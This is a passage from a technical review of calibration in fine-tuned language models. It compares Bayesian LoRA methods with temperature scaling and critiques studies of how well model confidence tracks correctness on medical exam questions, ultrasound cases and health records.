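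*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers' own method, DALorRA, learns from the data how often to mask each component of the adapter. It had the lowest expected calibration error on five of the six datasets, but it led the next-best method by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, less than its own variation between runs. Learning the masking probabilities did seem to matter. When the researchers instead masked a fixed number of components at random, the best number differed between datasets, and even that number gave worse results than DALorRA.

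BLoB and TFB also had similar ECEs in this comparison, at 8.8 and 8.2 on WinoGrande-Small and 3.4 and 3.6 on WinoGrande-Medium. Only BLoB learns its noise during training, so the similarity suggests much of the improvement comes from averaging over noisy adapters, and following Bayes' rule closely matters less.

### Laplace-LoRA's score on easy questions

In the ScalaBL paper, Laplace-LoRA answered 95.3% of ARC-Easy questions correctly but had an ECE of 33.8, nearly all of which must be underconfidence. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so it can exceed a bin's accuracy by at most the bin's error rate. Across all bins, overconfidence can therefore contribute at most 4.7 points, the overall error rate. Underconfidence accounts for at least 29.1 points, and the average confidence must have been between 62% and 71%.

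A Laplace-LoRA adapter trained on OpenBookQA answered 95.6% of ARC-Easy questions correctly, with an ECE of only 2.0, so the questions themselves were not the problem. The problem seems to be the Gaussian that the method fitted after training on ARC-Easy. One plausible cause is a poor choice of the prior's width, which determines most of the noise when training examples barely constrain the weights.

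Scores for Laplace-LoRA also differ between papers. For Llama-2-7B on ARC-Easy, the ScalaBL paper repeats an ECE of 33.3 from the tables of Wang and colleagues, while Lin and colleagues give 3.4. Zhang and colleagues give 5.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, but with an NLL of 1.04, compared with 0.46 for ordinary fine-tuning. That ECE and NLL are hard to reconcile, because at 91% accuracy and with such a small ECE, an NLL of 1.04 would mean that when the model was wrong, it typically gave the right answer a probability below 1 in 10,000. A developer should check the calibration of a Laplace-LoRA adapter on held-out examples before using it, even though the method doesn't need such examples to choose its settings.

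### Larger base models

The ScalaBL paper repeated the test on Qwen2.5-32B with three seeds. It left out Laplace-LoRA because that method needed more than the graphics card's 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Method | WinoGrande-Small | WinoGrande-Medium | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 12.9 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 11.2 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
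| BLoB | 7.5 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| ScalaBL | 10.9 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning is much better calibrated here than on the 7-billion-parameter model, so Bayesian methods have less to correct. On OpenBookQA, BLoB and ScalaBL are slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The ensemble has the lowest ECE on four datasets. It takes longer to train but needs only three runs to answer a question, whereas BLoB and ScalaBL used ten.

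Some of these differences are too small to interpret. On ARC-Easy, every method answered almost 99% of the roughly 570 questions correctly, so each made only about seven mistakes.

Shorter training may also explain some of the larger model's better calibration. The researchers reduced the batch from four examples to two, apparently without increasing the number of steps, so the larger model would have trained on each dataset for half as many passes. Still, Lin and colleagues found similarly low ECE with the newer Qwen3-14B. Ordinary LoRA had an ECE of 4.3 on ARC-Challenge and 5.0 on OpenBookQA, and Bayesian-LoRA reduced these to 3.3 and 3.4.

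### The 84% reduction

Lin and colleagues report that Bayesian-LoRA reduces ECE by up to 84% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The 84% figure comes from Llama-2-7B on a single dataset, WinoGrande-Small, where ECE was 30.8 with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.9 with Bayesian-LoRA. Temperature scaling alone reduced ECE by 58%, to 12.8.

The table gives more of their results on that dataset. The last column is the NLL of a hypothetical model that has the same accuracy and whose confidence in every answer equals that accuracy.

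| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | NLL with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 68.0% | 30.8 | 2.75 | 0.63 |
| Ensemble of training checkpoints | 66.7% | 25.2 | 1.31 | 0.64 |
| Temperature scaling | 67.0% | 12.8 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 66.9% | 7.8 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| BLoB | 69.1% | 9.4 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 70.9% | 4.9 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Bayesian-LoRA has the lowest ECE, but its NLL is worse than temperature scaling's and even worse than the 0.69 a model would get by giving both options a probability of 50%. A few extremely confident mistakes can cause this. If one answer in 100 is wrong and the model gave the right option a probability of 0.0001, that answer adds 0.09 to the NLL but at most one percentage point to the ECE.

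A developer could get a better NLL on this dataset than any of the methods by measuring the model's accuracy on held-out questions and reporting that figure as its confidence in every answer, although such a score would be useless for deciding which answers to check.

### Temperature scaling on all six datasets

Lin and colleagues' results also allow a comparison with temperature scaling on the other datasets, which the ScalaBL paper doesn't include. These are the ECEs for Llama-2-7B.

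| Method | WinoGrande-Small | WinoGrande-Medium | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | BoolQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 30.8 | 24.9 | 26.1 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 7.4 | 18.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 12.8 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 7.8 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| BLoB | 9.4 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 4.9 | 3.0 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

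Temperature scaling lowers the average by 11.6 points, compared with 13.2 for the best Bayesian method. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling has the lowest ECE, half that of Bayesian-LoRA. It needs labelled held-out examples, but it takes only one run per question, whereas Bayesian-LoRA used four and BLoB used ten.

Bayesian-LoRA's results are stronger on accuracy and NLL. It has the highest accuracy on five of the six datasets, including 81.6% on OpenBookQA, compared with 77.7% for ordinary LoRA. It also has the best NLL on every dataset except the two versions of WinoGrande. On ARC-Challenge, its NLL is 0.77, compared with 0.90 for temperature scaling, although its ECE is higher.

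Training settings can change ECE as much as the choice of method. When Lin and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay, Bayesian-LoRA's ECE on WinoGrande-Small fell from 4.9 to 2.7. On WinoGrande-Medium, the tuned settings raised accuracy by two points but raised ECE from 3.0 to 7.9. With the original settings, C-LoRA had a lower ECE than Bayesian-LoRA on four of the six datasets.

Lin and colleagues suggest that better calibration would also improve selective prediction. A lower ECE doesn't show this, because the risk-coverage curve depends only on how the answers are ranked by confidence. To support the claim, they would need to report that curve or AUROC.

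### How equal were the conditions?

Lin and colleagues say they used label smoothing of 0.1 for every method in the comparison. If so, smoothing doesn't explain why Bayesian-LoRA did better than the others. But they report no run of Bayesian-LoRA without smoothing, so how much smoothing contributed to its results is unknown.

Lin and colleagues' results for at least one baseline, an older variational method called Bayes by Backprop, seem to come from an earlier paper. Its ECEs and NLLs on all six datasets match those that the ScalaBL paper repeats from Wang and colleagues for the same base model, although the accuracies match on only three. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to agree so closely, so this baseline may not have used the same label smoothing.

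Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant, which can't change accuracy, yet accuracy on WinoGrande-Small is 68.0% for ordinary LoRA and 67.0% with temperature scaling. The two results must come from different adapters, perhaps because the researchers chose a separate stopping point for each method.

The scoring rule could matter too. Most of the other papers score option letters, while Lin and colleagues score the text of each option. They average the log-probability over its $T_j$ tokens and convert the averages into probabilities:

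$$s_j = \frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{t=1}^{T_j}\log p(y_{j,t} \mid x, y_{j,1}, \dots, y_{j,t-1}), \qquad \pi_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Suppose two five-token options have total log-probabilities of −5 and −10. Using the totals gives the first option a probability of 99.3%, while using the per-token averages, −1 and −2, gives it only 73%. When all the options have the same length, averaging has the same effect as a temperature equal to that length. The comparison is still fair if every row uses averages, but averaging would favour Bayesian-LoRA over any overconfident baseline whose results came from scoring letters.

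### Unfamiliar subjects and medical exam questions

To test adapters under distribution shift, researchers usually train them on OpenBookQA and evaluate them on other datasets. The two ARC datasets, which are meant to represent a small shift, were hardly a shift for Qwen2.5-7B. The ordinary adapter trained on OpenBookQA answered 90.9% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly, slightly more than the 89.5% for an adapter trained on ARC-Challenge itself.

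For the larger shift, Lin and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on four groups of MMLU subjects. The health group covers anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, human aging, nutrition, professional medicine and virology. The table gives ECEs, with OpenBookQA for comparison.

| Method | OpenBookQA | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 9.8 | 34.2 | 38.4 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
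| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| Laplace-LoRA, last layer only | 5.4 | 30.3 | 39.7 | 33.6 | 33.5 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 3.5 | 14.5 | 12.8 | 23.9 | 17.6 |
| BLoB | 3.8 | 12.6 | 22.3 | 25.3 | 16.4 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7 | 11.1 | 20.4 | 16.5 | 12.9 |

On the health questions, Bayesian-LoRA's ECE is little more than a third of ordinary LoRA's. It also has the lowest ECE in computer science and law, though temperature scaling does better in engineering. Lin and colleagues argue that corrections made after training become outdated when the questions change, and that uncertainty learned during training holds up better. Their results only partly support this. From OpenBookQA to the health questions, ECE rose by 7.2 points for Bayesian-LoRA and 10.2 for temperature scaling, but by 12.6 for BLoB, which also learns its uncertainty during training. The result for temperature scaling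 varied by about six points between seeds, so the gap between it and Bayesian-LoRA is uncertain.

No method was accurate enough on the health questions to be useful, with accuracy ranging from 47% to 51%. If all of the ECE is overconfidence, ordinary LoRA had an average confidence of about 83% and was right 48% of the time, while Bayesian-LoRA had an average confidence of about 64% and was right 51% of the time. Bayesian-LoRA's NLL was 1.20. A model that gave each of the four options 25% would score 1.39, and a model with the same accuracy as Bayesian-LoRA that always gave its chosen answer 50.6% and split the rest equally would score 1.24. Bayesian-LoRA's confidence was therefore only slightly more informative than its overall accuracy. The health questions are also exam questions with fixed options, so the results don't show how the methods would perform on patients' records.

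The ScalaBL researchers used chemistry and physics questions instead. On chemistry, Qwen2.5-7B was right about half the time. ECE was 23.3 for ordinary LoRA, 19.5 for the ensemble, 16.9 for ScalaBL, 16.2 for BLoB and 14.3 for Laplace-LoRA, which had the lowest accuracy, 48.8%. Each subject had only about 100 questions. On a test of that size, a perfectly calibrated model whose answers were spread evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 10 by chance. Averaging over eight seeds doesn't remove this error, because every run answers the same questions.

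These results don't show that ScalaBL detects less uncertainty than BLoB on unfamiliar inputs, although in theory it should, because its noise vanishes where the adapter has no effect. On physics, ScalaBL had an ECE of 16.3 and BLoB had 16.9. Either the predicted weakness rarely matters in a real model, or a test with 100 questions per subject is too small to reveal it.

### Mathematics and free text

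Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned larger models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems that the models solve by writing out their reasoning.

| Method | Qwen2.5-14B: accuracy | ECE | NLL | Qwen3-30B: accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.8% | 12.2 | 2.17 | 61.8% | 9.0 | 1.10 |
| Temperature scaling | 49.9% | 10.7 | 1.96 | 61.7% | 8.9 | 1.02 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 49.8% | 7.1 | 0.81 | 61.8% | 7.1 | 0.90 |
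| BLoB | 47.2% | 8.4 | 1.21 | 60.4% | 7.2 | 0.99 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 51.1% | 5.8 | 0.51 | 61.9% | 6.3 | 0.72 |

Here the Bayesian methods outperform temperature scaling more clearly than on multiple-choice questions. However, the ECE and NLL describe the model's predictions of the reasoning text, so they seem closer to measuring text calibration than confidence in the final answer. A model can predict every word of a standard method correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong, so a user can't judge from these scores how far to trust the solution.

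The same problem affects a smaller test on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. After training Qwen3-14B on earlier competitions, Lin and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA and Bayesian-LoRA each solved 24 of the 30 problems, one more than the model solved before fine-tuning. Ordinary LoRA raised the ECE of the reasoning text from 9.1 to 11.3, while Bayesian-LoRA lowered it to 5.3.

The WikiText-2 task is to predict the next token in encyclopedia articles. Ordinary LoRA already had an ECE of 1.5 on this task, and Bayesian-LoRA had an ECE of 1.4. The small gap fits the theory that training on running text favours calibration on text, which leaves a posterior little to improve.

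Zhang and colleagues ran a test closer to the problem of hallucination. They had Llama-3.1-8B write its own answers to TriviaQA questions, drew several adapters from the posterior, and used the share of matching answers as the confidence.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LoRA | 62.6% | 10.1 | 0.784 |
| BLoB | 64.4% | 4.5 | 0.819 |
| TFB | 63.5% | 5.5 | 0.807 |
| DALorRA | 66.9% | 5.2 | 0.821 |

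Agreement between adapters ranked right answers above wrong ones about 80% of the time, but the comparison doesn't include an ordinary adapter that answers each question several times. Kang and colleagues measured agreement among answers from a similar model, LLaMA-3 8B, without any distribution over weights, and two of these agreement scores had AUROCs of about 0.80 on TriviaQA. The two experiments differ in training and in how they compare answers, so they don't establish whether the posterior helped, but they do show that any advantage over ordinary repeated sampling could be small.

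### Frozen weights and false beliefs

The most basic objection to all these methods is that they treat only the adapter as uncertain. The adapted model depends on both the frozen weights $W_0$ and the adapter $\Delta$. If both were uncertain, the epistemic uncertainty would have two parts:

$$I[y; W_0, \Delta \mid x] = I[y; W_0 \mid x] + I[y; \Delta \mid W_0, x]$$

The first term measures how much the answer depends on the outcome of pretraining, and the second measures how much it depends on the adapter once the frozen weights are known. An adapter posterior estimates only the second term, and only for the one base model that the developer has.

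Suppose two equally plausible pretraining runs produce models that give a medical myth probabilities of 95% and 5%, and fine-tuning on another subject changes neither figure. The average is 50%, and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.71 bits, all of it in the first term. If a developer has only the 95% model, every sampled adapter will give the myth about 95%, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty will be close to zero.

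Most of the model is also frozen. Yang and colleagues put adapters only on the attention layers' query and value matrices and on the output layer, so the other matrices have no uncertainty. Even where BLoB adds a rank-8 adapter to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the noise covers at most 32,768 of 16.8 million directions, or 0.2%. Wang and colleagues also centre BLoB's prior on the pretrained weights, so the method starts by assuming that those weights are right.

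Yang and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that pretraining uses far more data than fine-tuning and that large pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated, which is a good reason to begin with the adapter. But the total amount of data doesn't help with a fact that appeared only once, and it makes matters worse for a myth that appeared thousands of times. A model can also be well calibrated on average and still make many confident errors, as long as they are a small enough share of its confident answers.

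An adapter posterior can also expose weaknesses in the frozen weights indirectly. The adapters change how the model retrieves what it learned in pretraining, so a poorly supported answer may change from one adapter to the next. Suppose the gap between two answers varies across adapters with a standard deviation of one logit. If a false answer leads by 0.5 logits on average, about 31% of the adapters will rank the other answer higher. If it leads by 4, only about 1 in 30,000 will. Disagreement among adapters can therefore reveal a false answer with a narrow lead, but it will almost always miss a myth that the model learned strongly.

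The TriviaQA results partly support this second answer. The questions cover facts that the model would mostly have learned in pretraining, and agreement between adapters still helped identify errors. But repeated sampling from a single adapter would also detect many cases where one answer only narrowly leads another. With a lead of 0.5 logits, for example, the sampled answers would split about 62 to 38.

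Last-layer Laplace-LoRA provides some evidence for the objection. On OpenBookQA, treating only the last layer as uncertain gave an ECE of 5.4, not far above the 3.5 for the whole adapter. On the health questions, the last-layer version had an ECE of 33.5, almost the same as ordinary LoRA, while the full version had 17.6. Fixing more weights seems to have left out much of the uncertainty about unfamiliar questions, and freezing the base model may leave out more. But the last-layer version had a slightly better NLL than the full one, 1.31 against 1.35, so this evidence is weak.

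A better test would use questions that invite common misconceptions and compare answers from one ordinary adapter with the same number of answers from several posterior samples. If the posterior samples had a clearly higher AUROC, they would be detecting something that repeated sampling from one adapter misses. To estimate the uncertainty left over from pretraining, researchers would also need to compare several separately pretrained base models, which would take far more computation than fitting an adapter.

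## How well confidence tracks correctness in medicine

Most tests of models' confidence in medicine use multiple-choice exam questions, which are easy to grade. Recent models get most of these questions right, so even a model whose stated confidence is always high can look fairly well calibrated. On harder cases, the same models' accuracy falls much further than their stated confidence. The newest models in these studies, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, came out in 2025 and have successors, so the results are better evidence about the confidence scores than about current products.

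### Stated confidence on exam questions

In a study from the Charité hospital in Berlin, *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on MedMCQA, a large set of questions from Indian medical exams. Each model answered 2,000 questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and explained its answers. The researchers then showed the model each answer in a second prompt and asked how certain it was, from 0 to 100.

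The table gives averages across the specialties. The last column is the ECE each model would have had if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer, which equals its error rate.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
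| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only the fifth best calibrated. Its ECE is almost the same as the value in the last column, which suggests that its stated confidence was close to 100% nearly every time.

Boie and colleagues suggest that larger models assess themselves better, because ECE was 0.092 for GPT-5-nano and 0.063 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 also made fewer mistakes. ECE was 60% of the error rate for GPT-5-nano and 71% for GPT-5, so GPT-5's higher accuracy alone could explain its lower ECE.

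Some of the measured error is also noise, because each specialty had only 100 questions. A perfectly calibrated model with 88.6% accuracy would have an average ECE of about 0.025 if all its answers fell into one bin, and about 0.05 if they were spread evenly over four. Claude's ECE of 0.060 is not far above the second figure. Boie and colleagues don't report AUROC, so their results don't show how well a doctor could use the model's stated confidence to pick out wrong answers.

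### What an ECE of 0.10 says about confident errors

An ECE of 0.10 doesn't imply "confidently wrong" recommendations in at least one in ten decisions, although Boie and colleagues write that it does. Four imaginary systems with 100 answers each show this.

| Confidence in every answer | Right answers | ECE | Wrong answers | Wrong answers at 90% confidence or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
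| 65% | 55 | 0.10 | 45 | 0 |
| 99% | 89 | 0.10 | 11 | 11 |
| 90% | 90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The first system is underconfident and makes no mistakes. The second makes many, but none with high confidence. The last is perfectly calibrated but gives ten wrong answers at 90% confidence, almost as many as the third.

If a system is overconfident in every confidence bin, an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 means that at least 10% of its answers are wrong, because confidence can't exceed 100%. The ECE doesn't show how confident the system was in those wrong answers. GPT-4o may well have been confidently wrong on more than one question in ten, but checking this requires counting its wrong answers above a chosen confidence level.

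Real data also show a pattern close to the first row. Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, report a method that misdiagnosed only 2.5% of cases but had an average ECE of 0.278. With so few misdiagnoses, nearly all of its calibration error must have been underconfidence.

### Differences between specialties

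Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Skin diseases also had the highest accuracy and social and preventive medicine the lowest, so the gap in ECE may mostly reflect how hard the questions were. Boie and colleagues suggest that training data may cover dermatology better and that preventive medicine may have more ambiguous answers, but they tested neither explanation and did not control for difficulty.

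The threefold difference is probably exaggerated, because it compares the two most extreme of 20 small samples. If all 20 specialties were equally hard, with an accuracy of 88%, average accuracy in the best and worst specialties would differ by 5 to 12 percentage points by chance alone, depending on how often the six models missed the same questions. If stated confidence also hardly varied, ECE would differ by nearly as much. The observed difference in ECE was 10 points.

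Some of the variation between specialties seems to be real, because GPT-4o's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points across them and chance alone would produce about 3.5. Boie and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting calibration for each specialty, but 100 questions per specialty are too few to rank all 20.

### Token probability and stated confidence

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared two scores for nine models on 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing exam. The first score was the confidence, from 0 to 100, that the model stated along with the letter of its answer. The second was the probability that the model gave to the token for that letter. The table shows the AUROC of both scores for six of the models.

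| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2-9b | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

For all nine models, token probability was better than stated confidence at ranking answers by correctness. Stated confidence was unlikely to rank them well because the models gave round figures above 80 whether they were right or wrong. GPT-3.5's stated confidence was above the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers for 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones.

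In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. GPT-4o would answer about 72% of the questions and get 2% of those wrong with the best threshold on token probability, compared with about 62% answered and 5% of those wrong with the best threshold on stated confidence. Bentegeac and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same questions, so both results are somewhat optimistic. The best token-probability threshold rounds to 100%, so a rule such as "trust anything above 90%" would let through many more errors.

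This difference barely shows in the Brier score, which was 0.09 for GPT-4o's token probability and 0.10 for its stated confidence. Both are about what the model would get by reporting its overall accuracy of 89% as its confidence in every answer. Gemma 2-9b's token probability ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74, but its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 the model would get by stating 50% every time. A developer could use Gemma's token probability to decide which answers to check first, but not as the probability that an answer is right.

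Token probability predicted correctness less well on exam questions from mainland China, where its AUROC was 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b. The models in this study answered with a letter without writing out their reasoning first. A model that does write out its reasoning has often chosen an option before it reaches the letter, so the letter's probability may be close to 100% even if the reasoning is wrong. Bentegeac and colleagues could not include Claude or Gemini because their providers did not offer token probabilities at the time.

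### Agreement on questions designed to mislead

Developers can measure how often a model's repeated answers agree without using token probabilities, but this measure misses errors that the model repeats. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a set of 100 questions that invite such errors. Each question uses familiar details to suggest a habitual answer but includes something that makes that answer wrong. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually points to a possible brain bleed, but this patient has no brain. Seeking more information is an option in 53 of the questions.

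Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 with 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50% each, and OpenAI's o1 with 48%. o1's answer to one question included the false claim that special cuffs exist for measuring blood pressure on the forehead.

Kim and colleagues measured confidence by asking each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days. All the leading models were overconfident by this measure, and smaller models were more so.

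The method may have inflated the agreement between repeated answers. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, so the model always chose its most probable token. If a model gives one option a probability of 40% and the next 35%, at a temperature of zero it will pick the first nearly every time, and agreement will be close to 100%. Sampling at a higher temperature would have produced more varied answers, which would have revealed the uncertainty.

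Kim and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed. DeepSeek-R1 answered nine of them correctly in at least 11 of 15 attempts, and another eight correctly in four attempts or fewer. They call the model "confidently incorrect" on those eight, but its wrong answers to a question could have been spread over several options, which would mean low agreement between attempts.

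These questions show that a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer when a question resembles a familiar one. They can't show how often a model's answers agree but are wrong in ordinary practice, because Kim and colleagues wrote them to cause failures and accept that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases.

### Confidence on ultrasound cases

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, tested four models on 94 quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case combined images with a short history and multiple-choice options. The models answered each case 20 times and stated their confidence each time.

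The table compares three scores. The first is the confidence stated with the first answer. The second is based on the entropy of the 20 answers, scaled so that full agreement scores 1. The third, which Han and colleagues devised, multiplies an option's share of the answers by the average confidence stated for it. If 12 of the 20 answers choose an option with an average confidence of 80%, its score is 0.6 × 80% = 48%.

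| Model | Accuracy of first answer | Stated: ECE | Stated: AUROC | Agreement: ECE | Agreement: AUROC | Combined: ECE | Combined: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.208 | 0.532 | 0.119 | 0.779 | 0.122 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.176 | 0.719 | 0.140 | 0.755 | 0.098 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | 0.340 | 0.706 | 0.266 | 0.671 | 0.192 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 0.468 | 0.597 | 0.377 | 0.576 | 0.356 | 0.629 |

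For Claude Sonnet 4.5, stated confidence had the highest AUROC and the highest ECE. With only 94 cases, though, the confidence intervals for Claude's three AUROCs overlap almost completely. The contrast was clearer for Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model. Its first stated confidence ranked its answers little better than chance, but agreement ranked them well.

Good calibration on exam questions did not carry over to these cases. Claude had the lowest ECE in the Charité study, 0.060, but its ECE on these cases was 0.340. GPT-5's rose from 0.063 to 0.176, and GPT-4o's from 0.127 to 0.468. The prompts and settings differed, but the main reason seems to be that the models did not lower their confidence enough on harder cases. Claude's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower than on MedMCQA, yet if all its calibration error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence was still about 83%.

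All four models would have had better (lower) Brier scores if they had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence in every case. Gemini, for example, scored 0.229, but would have scored 0.190 with a constant confidence of 74.5%, its overall accuracy. In an earlier radiology study that Han and colleagues cite, GPT-4V was right less than half the time even at its highest stated confidence.

The combined score did best overall, but part of its advantage in calibration is automatic. Multiplying the stated confidence by a number no greater than 1 cannot raise it, and lowering it tends to help an overconfident model. Han and colleagues also devised the score on the same 94 cases they tested it on, and they say it needs testing on new data. The score is also slow to compute. GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average to answer a case once and about 29 minutes to answer it 20 times, although ten answers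 seemed to be enough.

### Diagnoses from written cases

Sharma and colleagues tested six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on written case descriptions, including MultiCaRe, a set of published case reports that they limited to seven diagnostic categories. The table gives average results on MultiCaRe for four common scores and three versions of the researchers' own method.

| Score | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
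|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 46% | 0.333 | 0.760 |
| Stated confidence | 52–54% | 0.157 | 0.695 |
| Agreement between reworded prompts | 52% | 0.213 | 0.694 |
| Agreement between samples | 77% | 0.187 | 0.584 |
| M-SMC | 96% | 0.032 | 0.923 |
| D-SMC | 96% | 0.195 | 0.875 |
| ABI | 97.5% | 0.278 | 0.883 |

M-SMC had the best calibration and discrimination, but the other methods ranked differently on the two measures. Of the four common scores, token probability had the worst calibration but the best discrimination. Agreement between samples had a lower ECE than ABI but was far worse at identifying errors, so a developer choosing between them by ECE alone would pick the score that barely separates right diagnoses from wrong ones. The low sampling temperature of 0.2 may have made agreement less informative.

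The researchers' method has the language model write imaginary case descriptions for every candidate diagnosis, rather than asking it for a diagnosis. A second model converts these and the real case into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Diagnoses whose imaginary cases are closest to the real one gain probability over several rounds. M-SMC produces a distribution over the diagnoses, while D-SMC produces a distribution over their probabilities. ABI is a small network trained to reproduce D-SMC's results much faster.

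Like the adapter methods, M-SMC is Bayesian, but it treats the diagnosis as uncertain and leaves the model's weights fixed. A doctor can therefore supply prior probabilities based on, for example, a patient's risk factors. In a test with three mouth conditions, Sharma and colleagues deliberately chose priors that favoured a wrong diagnosis and gave the right one a probability of only 14%. M-SMC raised that probability to 94% on average.

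A much simpler method did about as well as M-SMC when labelled cases were available. For one of the six models, the researchers built a classifier that compared each case's embedding with a typical embedding for each diagnosis, then corrected the classifier's confidence with temperature scaling. It had an ECE of 0.0145 and an AUROC of 0.950, compared with 0.0166 and 0.922 for M-SMC. Much of M-SMC's advantage over the common scores may therefore come from the embeddings. M-SMC is still useful for a rare disease or a new set of diagnoses, where a developer may have no labelled cases for temperature scaling.

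### From fixed options to real patients

All the studies so far gave the model a list of possible answers, but a doctor seeing a new patient has no such list. Han and colleagues excluded 236 of their initial 330 quiz cases because they had no multiple-choice options. Without options, the right diagnosis may not appear in any of a model's answers, however many it gives. The evaluator also has to decide whether a more general name for the same disease counts as correct, which affects both accuracy and any measure of agreement.

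A fixed list causes a different problem when the patient's disease isn't on it. Sharma and colleagues tested this with symptom descriptions that matched none of six listed diseases. M-SMC appropriately gave all six nearly equal probability, with an entropy of about 2.5 bits out of a possible 2.58. Token probabilities were more concentrated, with an entropy between 1.0 and 2.1 bits. M-SMC can therefore indicate that no listed disease fits, but it can't identify the missing one.

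Exam questions and published case reports are also tidier than clinical notes. Someone has already selected the relevant findings, and in a case report the diagnosis is usually known. Notes can be long, repetitive and contradictory, and the decisive test may not have been done yet. Low error on exam questions is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence in a diagnosis drawn from notes is reliable.

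Predicting outcomes from patient records differs from answering exam questions, which have right answers that a better model could find. Nobody can know for certain whether a patient will need intensive care tomorrow, so much of the uncertainty is aleatoric, and a prediction of 10% can be the best possible.

### Ensembles on health records

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Clinical Tasks with (Large) Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to reduce miscalibration in outcome prediction. They used the records of 6,739 Stanford patients to predict ten yes-or-no outcomes, such as a hospital stay of more than seven days or an abnormal laboratory result. Their main model was a transformer trained on the medical codes of 2.57 million patients instead of ordinary text. For each outcome, they trained a small decoder network on the transformer's output.

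They compared three methods: a single decoder, Monte Carlo dropout, and an ensemble of five decoders with different random seeds and training settings. The last column gives the ensemble's NLL. Assigning every patient a probability of 50% would give an NLL of 0.693.

| Outcome | Single decoder: ECE | Dropout: ECE | Ensemble: ECE | Ensemble: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long hospital stay | 0.258 | 0.223 | 0.166 | 0.875 |
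| Transfer to intensive care | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.329 |
| Low platelets | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.018 | 0.136 |
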